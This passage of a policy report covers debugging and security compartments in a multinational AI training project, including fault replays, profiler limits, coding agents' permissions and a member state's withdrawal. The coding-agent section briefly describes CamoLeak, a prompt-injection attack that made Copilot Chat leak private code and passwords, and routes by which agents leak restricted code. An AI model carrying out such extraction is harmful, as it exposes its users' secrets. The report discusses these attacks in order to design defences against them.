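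*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports tests on defective machines. During pretraining, the loss stayed close to normal while the weights drifted away from their correct values. During fine-tuning, which is closer to the team's work, some machines caused the loss to jump and, in a few cases, ruined the weights completely. A normal loss curve therefore can't rule out a faulty chip, so the platform has to test the machines itself.

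At ByteDance, each machine loads the same reference model, performs one training step on a fixed input, and passes only if its result matches the others bit for bit. Wan and colleagues give the reference model the same structure as the model being trained. Sharing the whole test with all eight members of a joint project would reveal that structure, so the project would have to use a public model instead, and the test might then miss a fault that only the real structure triggers.

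### Replaying the jump

The platform can narrow down the cause without showing anyone the code. It repeatedly reruns the 150 steps after the checkpoint at step 40,900, changing one thing in each run.

| Change | Does the jump return? | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | The fault wasn't a passing one |
| Different machines | Yes | The chips are probably sound |
| More precise arithmetic | Yes | Rounding and overflow in the model's numbers are unlikely |
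| Skip the batch at step 41,000 | No | The batch is involved |
| Return to version 212 of the code | No | The new code is involved |

Each replay takes half an hour and gives the team one yes-or-no answer. In this case, the old code handles the batch correctly and the new code works without it, so both the batch and the new code appear to be involved. The platform can resume the run with version 212 while somebody looks for the bug.

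ByteDance also prefers to restart first and find the exact cause later. Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 chips each, removing machines that had failed automatic checks resolved about 33 per cent of failures. Retrying resolved 23 per cent, and reverting to older code another 9 per cent. These figures cover failures of every kind, and loss jumps may be harder to fix. But a platform can make all three repairs without showing sealed code to the person whose run has failed.

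Replays are less useful when a fault comes and goes. ByteDance's engineers once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find chips that made unpredictable errors with a particular type of number. For such cases, Wan and colleagues test the machines in overlapping groups. With 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, they first form six groups of four neighbours. Suppose the fault appears in the group containing machines 12 to 15. They then regroup the machines by taking every sixth one, and the fault appears in the group containing machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups, so it is the faulty one, assuming that there is only one and that it failed in both rounds. Only about 1 per cent of failures required this method.

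### What confidential mode switches off

Engineers normally run a profiler to look more closely at how a program uses a GPU. The profiler records when each kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, starts and finishes. Confidential mode restricts such tools by design.

Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's Nsight Systems profiler ran on their protected Blackwell server, but its GPU tracing turned off automatically. The standard function for timing GPU work could return negative durations. NVIDIA (2025) lists that function as "Inaccurate. Not recommended" in confidential mode. According to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, the more detailed Nsight Compute profiler doesn't support confidential mode.

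An article in ACM Queue describes NVIDIA's separate mode for debugging performance, CC DevTools, which shows up in the GPU's attestation report. NVIDIA says that attestation fails in this mode on its Hopper chips. Asad and Grunseid also had to enable a debug mode on Blackwell to time individual commands. The debug mode slowed the server, so they measured overall speed in separate runs.

In a joint project, the key servers in the eight capitals should not release their shares of the key to a machine in debug mode. Engineers could then get detailed timings or use the real weights, but not both at once. For timings, they could load random numbers instead of the weights, since a full-size model runs at nearly the same speed either way. However, debug mode removes the protection that keeps the host from reading the sealed training code, so this works only for code that the project is willing to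 show the host.

The restriction matters less for a loss jump than for a slow run, because a profiler mainly measures time, and the training program can check for overflows and measure gradients inside the protected area. If the run had slowed by 10 per cent instead, the engineers would have had to rely on the methods Asad and Grunseid recommend: timing the whole job, profiling the main processor and marking the program's stages from there. These methods might show that the backward pass had become slower, but not which kernel was responsible.

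Even overall timings can mislead. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a GPU that earlier programs had left in a bad state appeared fully busy while working slowly. One early test showed a 16 per cent slowdown when the real figure was 2 per cent, so they rebooted between tests.

### Who may attach a debugger

A debugger pauses a running program and shows what is in its memory. It would probably be the quickest way to see what version 213 does with the troublesome batch. But at level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require the operating system or the hypervisor to stop users in one compartment from attaching a debugger in another, even privileged users such as the post-training team's administrator.

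The rule is awkward for this job because the running program's memory holds the pretraining team's code and the post-training team's judgments, which belong to different compartments. A debugger would show both to whoever used it, so on a strict reading neither team may attach one. The project can often avoid this problem by running each team's code as a separate program, as it does with the engineers' own loss functions. But this fault appears only when the sealed code handles the post-training team's data, so it would disappear if the two were separated.

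### Four ways to find the bug

The bug is in the counter that version 213 uses to number the activations it is processing. The counter is a 32-bit integer, which can count to about 2.1 billion. At 25,600 activations per word fragment, it runs out after 83,886 fragments. The code then reads activations from the wrong place without reporting an error. The batch at step 41,000 contained a judgment of 95,000 fragments, which the software had to process in one piece.

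The project can look for such a bug in four ways without showing the code to the whole team. The times below are rough guesses.

| Method | Time needed | What the team learns about the recipe | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered error report | Seconds | Almost nothing | Misses the bug, since the program reported no error |
| Small stand-in model with a public recipe | Hours or days | Nothing | Misses the bug |
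| Cleared colleague who investigates and reports | One to three days | A sentence or two | Finds the bug if the team mentions the long judgment |
| Supervised session | A day to arrange, two hours to hold | Perhaps 400 lines of code | Finds the bug |

Filtered reports are more useful when a run stops making progress. In that case, Wan and colleagues compare the lists of functions each machine is running and suspect the machines whose lists differ from the majority. A joint project's software could make the same comparison and return only the machine numbers, so the team would see no function names. In one such case, ByteDance's system automatically identified and replaced six machines. Training had already resumed when engineers established, after several days of tests, that two of the six had defective chips.

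The cleared colleague would be a pretraining engineer who can read version 213. He has to learn something about the team's data, so information passes in both directions. He also has to word his answer carefully, because if he said that documents fail above 83,886 fragments, someone could divide the counter's limit by that number and get the model's width. He could instead tell the team to keep documents under 50,000 fragments until Friday, which is enough for them to carry on working. He might be reluctant to blame his own team's code, but the replays have already shown that version 212 works.

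For supervised sessions, the project could adopt a level 3 measure from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who recommend temporary privileges that cover a stated task, expire automatically and leave a record. An investigator from the team of 40 would sit with the pretraining engineer for two hours while he ran the debugger on a test copy of the job. An observer from a third member state would watch, and the platform would add every line shown on the screen to the investigator's exposure record. Because the pretraining engineer runs the debugger, nobody attaches it from another compartment, but the investigator still sees sealed code.

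A single session reveals little, but if each of the five investigators had one session a week and saw 400 new lines each time, they would together see 100,000 lines in 50 weeks, which could be the entire training code. The project should therefore limit the combined number of sessions for each member's staff.

Here the colleague is the better choice, because the run is continuing on version 212 and a three-day wait does little harm. If there were no working version to go back to, 2,000 chips would sit idle, wasting 48,000 chip-hours a day, and a supervised session would be easier to justify.

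### Faults that appear only at full scale

The stand-in model doesn't reproduce the bug because it runs a public recipe, which doesn't contain the faulty code. Even if the project added that code, a small model with 4,096 activations per fragment wouldn't exhaust the counter until a document reached 524,288 fragments.

Other faults also depend on the size of the run. Suppose one chip in 10,000 sometimes calculates wrongly. A test on eight chips has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of including a bad one. The chance is 18 per cent for a run on 2,000 chips and 63 per cent for one on 10,000. Large runs also need thousands of machines to exchange data in the right order, so there are many more points at which they can end up waiting for one another.

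Some numerical errors appear only in a model that has trained for a long time, because large activations may develop gradually. A full-size model with random weights could expose the faulty counter, a memory shortage or a communication problem, but it probably wouldn't reproduce an overflow that depends on what the model has learned. To reproduce that overflow, the engineers need a late checkpoint, so they have to work inside the protected area.

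Thorough testing before a run starts can't prevent all of this, because the code keeps changing. Wan and colleagues describe a 1,000-GPU job that restarts split into 28 runs over ten days, partly because engineers kept adjusting the training method. They warn that new code can contain errors that small tests can't detect.

### Working without the source

The team trained for almost six days without reading the sealed code because it could rely on an interface, a fixed description of what a piece of code accepts and returns. In this example, the interface might specify that the code accepts documents of up to 100,000 fragments and returns the loss on each, which version 213 failed to do.

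The pretraining team could have noticed this before releasing the new version if the post-training team had supplied tests. One test might process documents of every permitted length with both versions and compare the results. The documents could contain random words, so the test would reveal the length of the post-training team's texts but not their content.

A good interface covers most routine work, but engineers also read code to learn things that nobody wrote down. For example, an engineer may want to know whether the software cuts off long judgments or splits them. She could change the last page of a judgment and see whether the loss changes, but that takes several jobs, while one line of code may show the answer. Whenever somebody asks such a question, the pretraining team should add the answer to the interface's description.

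The project might also consider giving staff compiled components, in which the source code has been translated into processor instructions. Compiling removes the comments and usually many of the names, but specialists can still reconstruct much of a program's logic, and fixed numbers such as a default learning rate may survive unchanged. Compiling would slow down a curious colleague, but not a government laboratory with a copy and a few months to study it. The compiled components should therefore stay sealed on the cluster, just like the source.

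Neither approach helps a researcher who wants to change the hidden part. Suppose an engineer thinks the model would follow long judgments better if its attention treated each section of a document separately. The interface may let her choose the maximum length but not change how attention works. After testing her idea on a small open model, she has to either ask the pretraining team to build it or join their compartment and accept its restrictions.

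A stable interface also limits the people who write the hidden code. They often make code faster by combining several steps into one kernel, which is difficult when one of the steps is on the other side of the interface. Over the three months that Wan and colleagues studied, ByteDance's staff interrupted jobs 9,582 times to change code or data, about 17 per cent of all interruptions. If a joint project allowed changes to the interface only once a quarter, the post-training team would face fewer unexpected changes, but some of those speed gains would be delayed.

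The project can reduce the problem by sealing less code. Software that saves checkpoints, replaces broken machines or draws loss curves reveals little about the model, so all members could read it. ByteDance published a detailed design of its fault-handling system, which suggests it saw little harm in rivals knowing it. The model definition, the data mixture and the optimizer are better candidates for sealing.

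### Giving a coding agent only its user's permissions

AI laboratories now report that models write most of their new code. An engineer can give a task to a coding agent, a model that searches the code, edits files and runs tests by itself. Limits on what people may read therefore achieve little unless they also apply to the agents.

An assistant that can search all the code is another confused deputy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that its suggestions can unintentionally reveal restricted parts. They also cite CamoLeak, a weakness in GitHub's Copilot Chat that researchers demonstrated in 2025. It let an attacker extract private source code and passwords by hiding instructions in text that the assistant reads, a technique called prompt injection.

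An agent should be able to read only what the engineer using it may read. The platform can start each agent under a temporary identity with the engineer's permissions, or fewer if the task needs less. If the agent starts other agents, they should get no more permissions than it has. Error reports sent to the agent also need the same filtering as those sent to the engineer, because the agent could otherwise repeat lines of sealed code to her.

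File permissions aren't enough, because agents usually find code through an index, a searchable copy of the whole collection. Some indexes store each passage as a list of numbers representing its meaning, from which a skilled attacker may be able to recover part of the text. The safest arrangement is a separate index for each compartment, where the agent searches only the indexes its user can read. If the project keeps one shared index, it has to remove forbidden passages before the model sees the results. Telling the model not to mention them would be much weaker protection. Even from the message "three results hidden", an engineer can learn that something relevant exists.

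Many agents also keep notes between sessions. An agent helping the pretraining team on Monday might record that version 213 fails on long documents because of the model's width. If it uses the same notes to help the post-training team on Tuesday, it may reveal this to them. Each set of notes should therefore belong to one person and one compartment, and carry the restrictions on everything the agent read while writing it. When an engineer changes compartments, the platform should lock the agent's notes from her previous one.

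Training data are the hardest part to control, because a model trained on restricted code retains what it learned no matter who is using it. At level 2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for a review before anyone trains a model on sensitive know-how, and for such models to stay within the same security boundary. In a joint project, that boundary should be the compartment. The project could train its general assistant only on public code and give each compartment a small add-on trained on that compartment's code. The platform would then load an add-on only for people allowed to read all of its training data. The project's own model is an obvious choice for the assistant, so its pretraining data should also exclude the project's internal code.

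Coding agents from outside companies send code to those companies' servers. RAND's level 4 bars developers who work with sensitive know-how from using them. A joint project would have to run its agents on its own cluster, which it would probably need to do anyway if the staff network has no outside connection.

An agent that stays within its user's permissions can still make those permissions more dangerous. An engineer might read 50 files in a day, while her agent could open thousands in an hour and summarise them for her. It could also design and analyse the experiments that reveal hidden settings, doing weeks of work in an afternoon. The exposure record should count everything the agent reads as available to its user, and limits on computing time should apply to their combined use.

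An agent that works only inside the pretraining compartment could also help with faults. It could read version 213, study the replay results and perhaps find the counter in minutes, where the cleared colleague needs days. The post-training team might try to trick it into revealing more, so the platform could restrict its replies to a fixed list, such as "faulty machine", "remove this batch" or "use shorter documents". With 16 permitted replies, each answer reveals at most four bits, so a thousand questions could extract at most 500 bytes. That is enough for a few dozen settings but not for the training code.

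## Testing the separation and handling a member's departure

The exposure record covers only the routes to information that the project knows about. If a forgotten backup server lets the team of 40 open the pretraining code, the record may not show it. The project has to search for such gaps and find out how much a team can infer from what it is allowed to see.

### Looking for gaps between compartments

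At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for an independent assessment of each compartment. Assessors try to get past its boundary through misconfigurations, shadow access paths (routes that avoid the official controls) and workflows that carry information between compartments. The organisation ranks the findings, tracks each one until it is fixed, and has assessors check that the fix works. The table gives an invented example of each weakness.

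| Weakness | Example | How assessors could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | All staff can open the folder of unfiltered error reports | Try every folder from an ordinary account |
| Shadow access path | A nightly backup copies the pretraining code to a server with outdated permissions | Trace every copy of a marked file |
| Cross-compartment workflow | Engineers paste lines from sealed logs into requests for help | Follow real requests from start to finish |

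RAND's experts rated exploiting misconfigurations as feasible even for amateurs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), some test environments were less isolated than the company and its testing partner believed, and neither noticed the misconfiguration until a later review.

The assessors are a risk too, because a list of open gaps would be very useful to a thief. Giving each compartment its own assessors limits what any of them learns, but they could miss a route whose two halves look harmless separately. To find such routes, the project could plant a file with a unique, meaningless phrase in each of its six compartments. Assessors with ordinary accounts in the other five would then look for each phrase in backups, search indexes, error reports and coding agents' answers. There would be 30 combinations to test, and nobody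 would have to read a real secret.

The project can also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones the assessors missed. Suppose it plants ten, and the assessors find eight of them along with 12 real faults. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the assessors have found about 80 per cent of the real faults, so there are about 15 in total and they have missed about three. The number missed is probably higher, because people can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of.

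### Trying to rebuild the recipe

Even if the access controls have no gaps, a team can combine the summaries and job results it is allowed to see and work out something the project meant to hide. A reconstruction test would measure how much a team could learn this way. An outside team would receive everything one national team had permission to see and try to reproduce the hidden recipe on a small model.

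The closest precedent comes from data protection. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, tells organisations to check supposedly anonymous data against a "motivated intruder" who is determined to identify the people behind it. Its guidance *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, now under review after a change in the law, describes an intruder who is reasonably competent, can use public records and AI chatbots, and may question people who know more. For valuable data, organisations should also consider intruders with specialist skills or equipment. The intruder may even have permission to use the data, which is the position of the national staff.

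*Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) explains why regulators wanted practical tests as well as theory. Britain's Department of Health had refused to release certain abortion statistics with counts below ten, in case they revealed something about individuals. In 2011 the High Court found the department's rules overcautious in some circumstances. A key reason was that the department had no practical evidence that anyone could identify the people concerned. The ICO cited the case when it recommended the intruder test the following year.

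Tudor and colleagues then ran such a test on census tables before publication. The intruders needed clearance to see secret material, so the researchers had to recruit them from the statistics office's own staff and contractors. Intruders stated their confidence in each claim they made. The office had swapped some similar households between areas, so an entry that seemed to describe one person might describe someone from elsewhere. Because one correct claim therefore proved little, the researchers planned to judge the protection by the percentage of claims that were correct.

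A joint project could adapt this as follows:

1. The project gives the test team everything in the national team's exposure record. It also provides an account with the same permissions, computing allowance and coding agents, because the national team can run experiments as well as read.
2. A control team of similar skill gets the same computing allowance but only public information.
3. Both teams write down what they think the hidden recipe contains, and how confident they are in each guess.
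4. Both train small models until one reaches a score that the project fixed in advance.
5. The pretraining team reaches the same score with the real recipe.

The testers must not know the recipe at the start, but they may learn much of it during the test. Researchers who are about to join the pretraining team would be a good choice, because they will soon be able to read the recipe anyway.

The test would take little compute compared with the main run. Training a model of one billion weights on 20 billion word fragments takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, a millionth of the project's pretraining compute. Even a thousand attempts would use 0.1 per cent of it.

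### Reading the result

In a hypothetical test, the control team needs 300 units of compute to reach the target score, the pretraining team needs 100 and the test team needs 180. The real recipe saves 200 units and the test team has saved 120, so the share it has recovered is:

(300 − 180) ÷ (300 − 100) = 60 per cent

The same result looks a little better for the project when expressed as time. At the eight-month halving rate that RAND cites, the field as a whole would take 12.7 months to get from 300 units to 100 and 5.9 months to get from 300 to 180, so the test team has gained about six months of a 13-month lead, or 46 per cent. Time is probably the more useful measure for the members, who want to know how soon a departing state could catch up, although the halving rate may have changed since 2023.

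Both figures depend heavily on the control team. If a better control team had needed only 240 units, the share recovered would have fallen from 60 to 43 per cent with no change in the test team's work. The project should use at least two control teams and repeat the best runs, because training results also vary by chance.

The test can also show which disclosures helped the test team most. Suppose the team repeats its best run with an ordinary public data mixture instead of the one it inferred, and needs 230 units. The share recovered drops from 60 to 35 per cent, so what the team learned about the data accounts for 25 of the 60 percentage points. The project could then give less detail in its answers about data and leave the other rules unchanged.

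### What small models miss

Some parts of a recipe, such as methods for preventing jumps in the loss or keeping thousands of chips synchronized, may matter only in large runs. A test team that knew none of these could still match the real recipe on a small model, and the project would wrongly conclude that it had no important secrets left to protect. The project could also mistake a technique for an important secret because it helps a small model, when it may do nothing for a large one.

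Testing models of several sizes helps. If the share recovered falls from 60 per cent with 100 million weights to 50 per cent with one billion and 40 per cent with ten billion, the hidden parts seem to matter more as models grow. But the project's model is a hundred times larger than the largest of these, and three points are a weak basis for extrapolating that far.

Counting only the compute for the successful run also leaves out the experiments that a team with the recipe could skip. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model excluded earlier research and trials of architectures, algorithms and data. A national team that had watched other approaches fail could avoid paying to try them again. The project should therefore record what each team spent on failed attempts.

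The test team also has less time and help than a government would. It might have six people for three months, while a member state could use its 40 staff, a national laboratory and several years. The staff would also remember conversations that nobody logged. So if the test team recovers a high share, that is good evidence that the separation has failed, but a low share is much weaker evidence that it works.

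A bad test result matters even if the member lacks chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone who can't use a stolen technique may sell it or pass it to someone who can.

The ICO advises organisations to reassess the risk when new attacks or datasets appear and before new recipients get access. A joint project should likewise repeat its test when coding agents improve, when a rival publishes a relevant method, and before a national team enters another compartment. Members should also agree beforehand what result would count as failure, because those that want looser rules will otherwise find reasons to call any result a success.

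### Measuring what the controls cost

A joint project could measure the burden on research in three simple ways from its own records, though each measure is easy to misread.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time for access | Hours from a request to a usable answer, for the typical request and the slowest tenth | The average may fall because people have stopped asking difficult questions |
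| Faults left unexplained | Share of failed runs with no known cause after 30 days | Some faults would remain unexplained even if staff could read all the code |
| Exceptions granted | Number granted, and how many outlast the task they were for | A low number may mean that staff have found an unofficial way round |

The pretraining team can read the code, so it is a useful comparison for the second measure. If it leaves 18 per cent of its faults unexplained and the post-training team leaves 30 per cent, the controls may account for some or all of the 12-percentage-point difference. The two teams' faults differ, so the project should compare similar ones, such as crashes caused by memory shortages.

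To study waiting time, the project could randomly send half of the low-risk questions to one reviewer instead of two, then compare how long the askers waited, how much work they finished and how often the reviewers disclosed too much. Short anonymous surveys would help find the questions that nobody submitted.

These measures are more useful alongside the reconstruction test. If the test team works out the share of older text in the training mix within two days, and hiding that share has left nine faults unexplained in three months, the project should stop hiding it. If the team can't reconstruct the training code, and sealing it leaves about the same number of faults unexplained, keeping it sealed may be justified.

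### When a member leaves

Suppose State 4 withdraws and recalls its 40 staff. For level 2 and above, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies to end a departing employee's access promptly, recover devices, confirm that no data remain in personal accounts and remind the person of their confidentiality obligations. They wrote this for individual employees, but a joint project has to do it for a whole team whose government is leaving, and also deal with the team's agents, jobs and keys. The first steps below prevent further losses, and the last two determine what has already been lost.

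1. **Suspend accounts and agents.** The project blocks all 40 accounts, badges and hardware keys at the same moment, so that nobody can react to a colleague's lockout. It stops every agent the staff started, including any that those agents launched in turn, and keeps their notes as evidence.
2. **End running jobs.** Jobs run under the platform's own temporary identities, so they continue after an engineer's account closes. The platform saves a checkpoint of each job, stops it, cancels the queue and holds back unreleased results. The other seven members can decide later which work to resume.
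3. **Replace keys and key shares.** Removing State 4's key server isn't enough, because its old share still works with any four others. The project creates new keys, splits them among the seven remaining states and re-encrypts its files. At 10 gigabytes a second, 100 full checkpoints would take about 33 hours. The seven states then destroy their old shares in case State 4 has kept an encrypted checkpoint. Once four of them have done so, nobody can assemble the five shares needed.
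4. **Expire copies.** RAND's level 4 requires working copies that become unreadable after a set time, when a project ends or when a device loses contact with the network. The project triggers this for every copy on State 4's devices, then collects the devices. It keeps its own copies of the documents, which it needs for the next step.
5. **Compile the exposure record.** Reviewers combine the entries for all 40 people. They look especially closely at the months before the announcement, because a government knows that it may leave long before it tells its partners.
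6. **Decide which hidden parts to treat as known.** The reviewers compare the exposure record with the latest reconstruction test and make a decision on each part.

The last step might produce a list like this:

| Hidden part | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Final test questions | State 4's eight testers could read and edit them | Write new ones |
| Limits that trigger alarms | Staff may have inferred them from refused requests | Change them |
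| Default learning rate | The team could calculate it from job results | Treat as known |
| Main shares of the data mixture | The test team guessed most of them correctly | Treat as known |
| Pretraining code | Error reports displayed 14 lines | Keep sealed |
| Plans for the next model | No entry in the record | Keep sealed |

The project can replace test questions and alarm limits within weeks, but it can't change the data mixture of a model it has already trained. It can only decide whether to keep hiding the mixture from the other members' staff.

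If State 4 knows that all its staff will be suspended on the day it announces its departure, it has a reason to give no warning, and the other members lose the chance of an orderly handover. The founding agreement could require six months' notice. Staff would lose system access at the start of that period but would still be paid to explain unfinished work in supervised meetings. Some of the 40 may want to resign from their national posts and stay. The project could consider them individually after a cooling-off period, although State 4 might still put pressure on them through their families or pensions.

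The members could rehearse the departure procedure each year with an invented ninth member. The project would give this member accounts, agents, scheduled jobs, keys and copies, carry out the procedure, and check an hour later what still works. If one of the member's agents can still open a file, for example, the platform failed to record who launched that agent.

### When the host state leaves

This procedure assumes that the remaining members control the cluster. If the host leaves, they can't rely on any step that takes place there.

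| Step | If State 4 leaves | If the host leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts and agents | The project does it at once | The host can ignore the instruction |
| End running jobs | The platform stops them | The other states stop renewing the program's permission |
| Replace keys and shares | On the cluster | On machines elsewhere; the old key may still be in the cluster's memory |
| Expire copies | On State 4's devices | The host keeps the storage and everything on it |
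| Compile the exposure record | From the cluster's log | From the copies in the other seven capitals |
| Decide what to treat as known | Based on the record and the test | The same, plus anything the host could have read from the hardware |

The other seven states should first set their key servers to refuse all requests from the cluster. They can do this from their own countries without the host's cooperation. They then have to get their staff out, about 280 people if the teams are equal in size. The host's police could delay the staff or seize their laptops, so staff should not have the only copy of anything.

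The seven can continue the project only if they prepared beforehand. A 12-terabyte checkpoint fits on one large disk, so a weekly shipment of encrypted disks would limit the loss to about a week of training. They also need encrypted copies of the sealed code and the training text. The text contains 20 trillion word fragments at four bytes each, or 80 terabytes, which takes only a few more disks. Replacing the chips is much harder, and a member with a second cluster would gain great influence over the other six.

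The seven would also have to decide whether the host has the weights. If their guards watched the machine rooms until the shutdown and saw nothing unusual, the host may have only encrypted files. If the host removed the guards while the model was running, the seven should assume it has copied the weights. The exposure record isn't enough to decide this, because an attack on the hardware leaves no entry in the log.

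### What no revocation can recover

Departing staff still remember what they learned on the project after their accounts are closed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that former employees often don't realise that what they know is confidential. An engineer from State 4 may sincerely regard the project's way of ordering training examples as ordinary professional experience. A confidentiality agreement can remind her that it is confidential, but her own government may not enforce the agreement.

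The recalled staff will also still have friends on the project, and may call to ask how a run turned out. The project should tell the remaining staff what State 4's team already knew and which subjects they can no longer discuss with that team.

The project also can't take back photographs, handwritten notes, models trained on its answers, or encrypted files that State 4 copied while it was a member. RAND's level 4 calls for encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The project would need to use it from the first checkpoint, since it can't re-encrypt a copy that someone else holds.

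State 4 can't take everything back either. Its graders and training methods have shaped the shared model, and reviewers from other states have read some of its code. The founding agreement could therefore let both sides keep using what they learned before the departure, which would probably work better than a ban that neither could verify the other was following.
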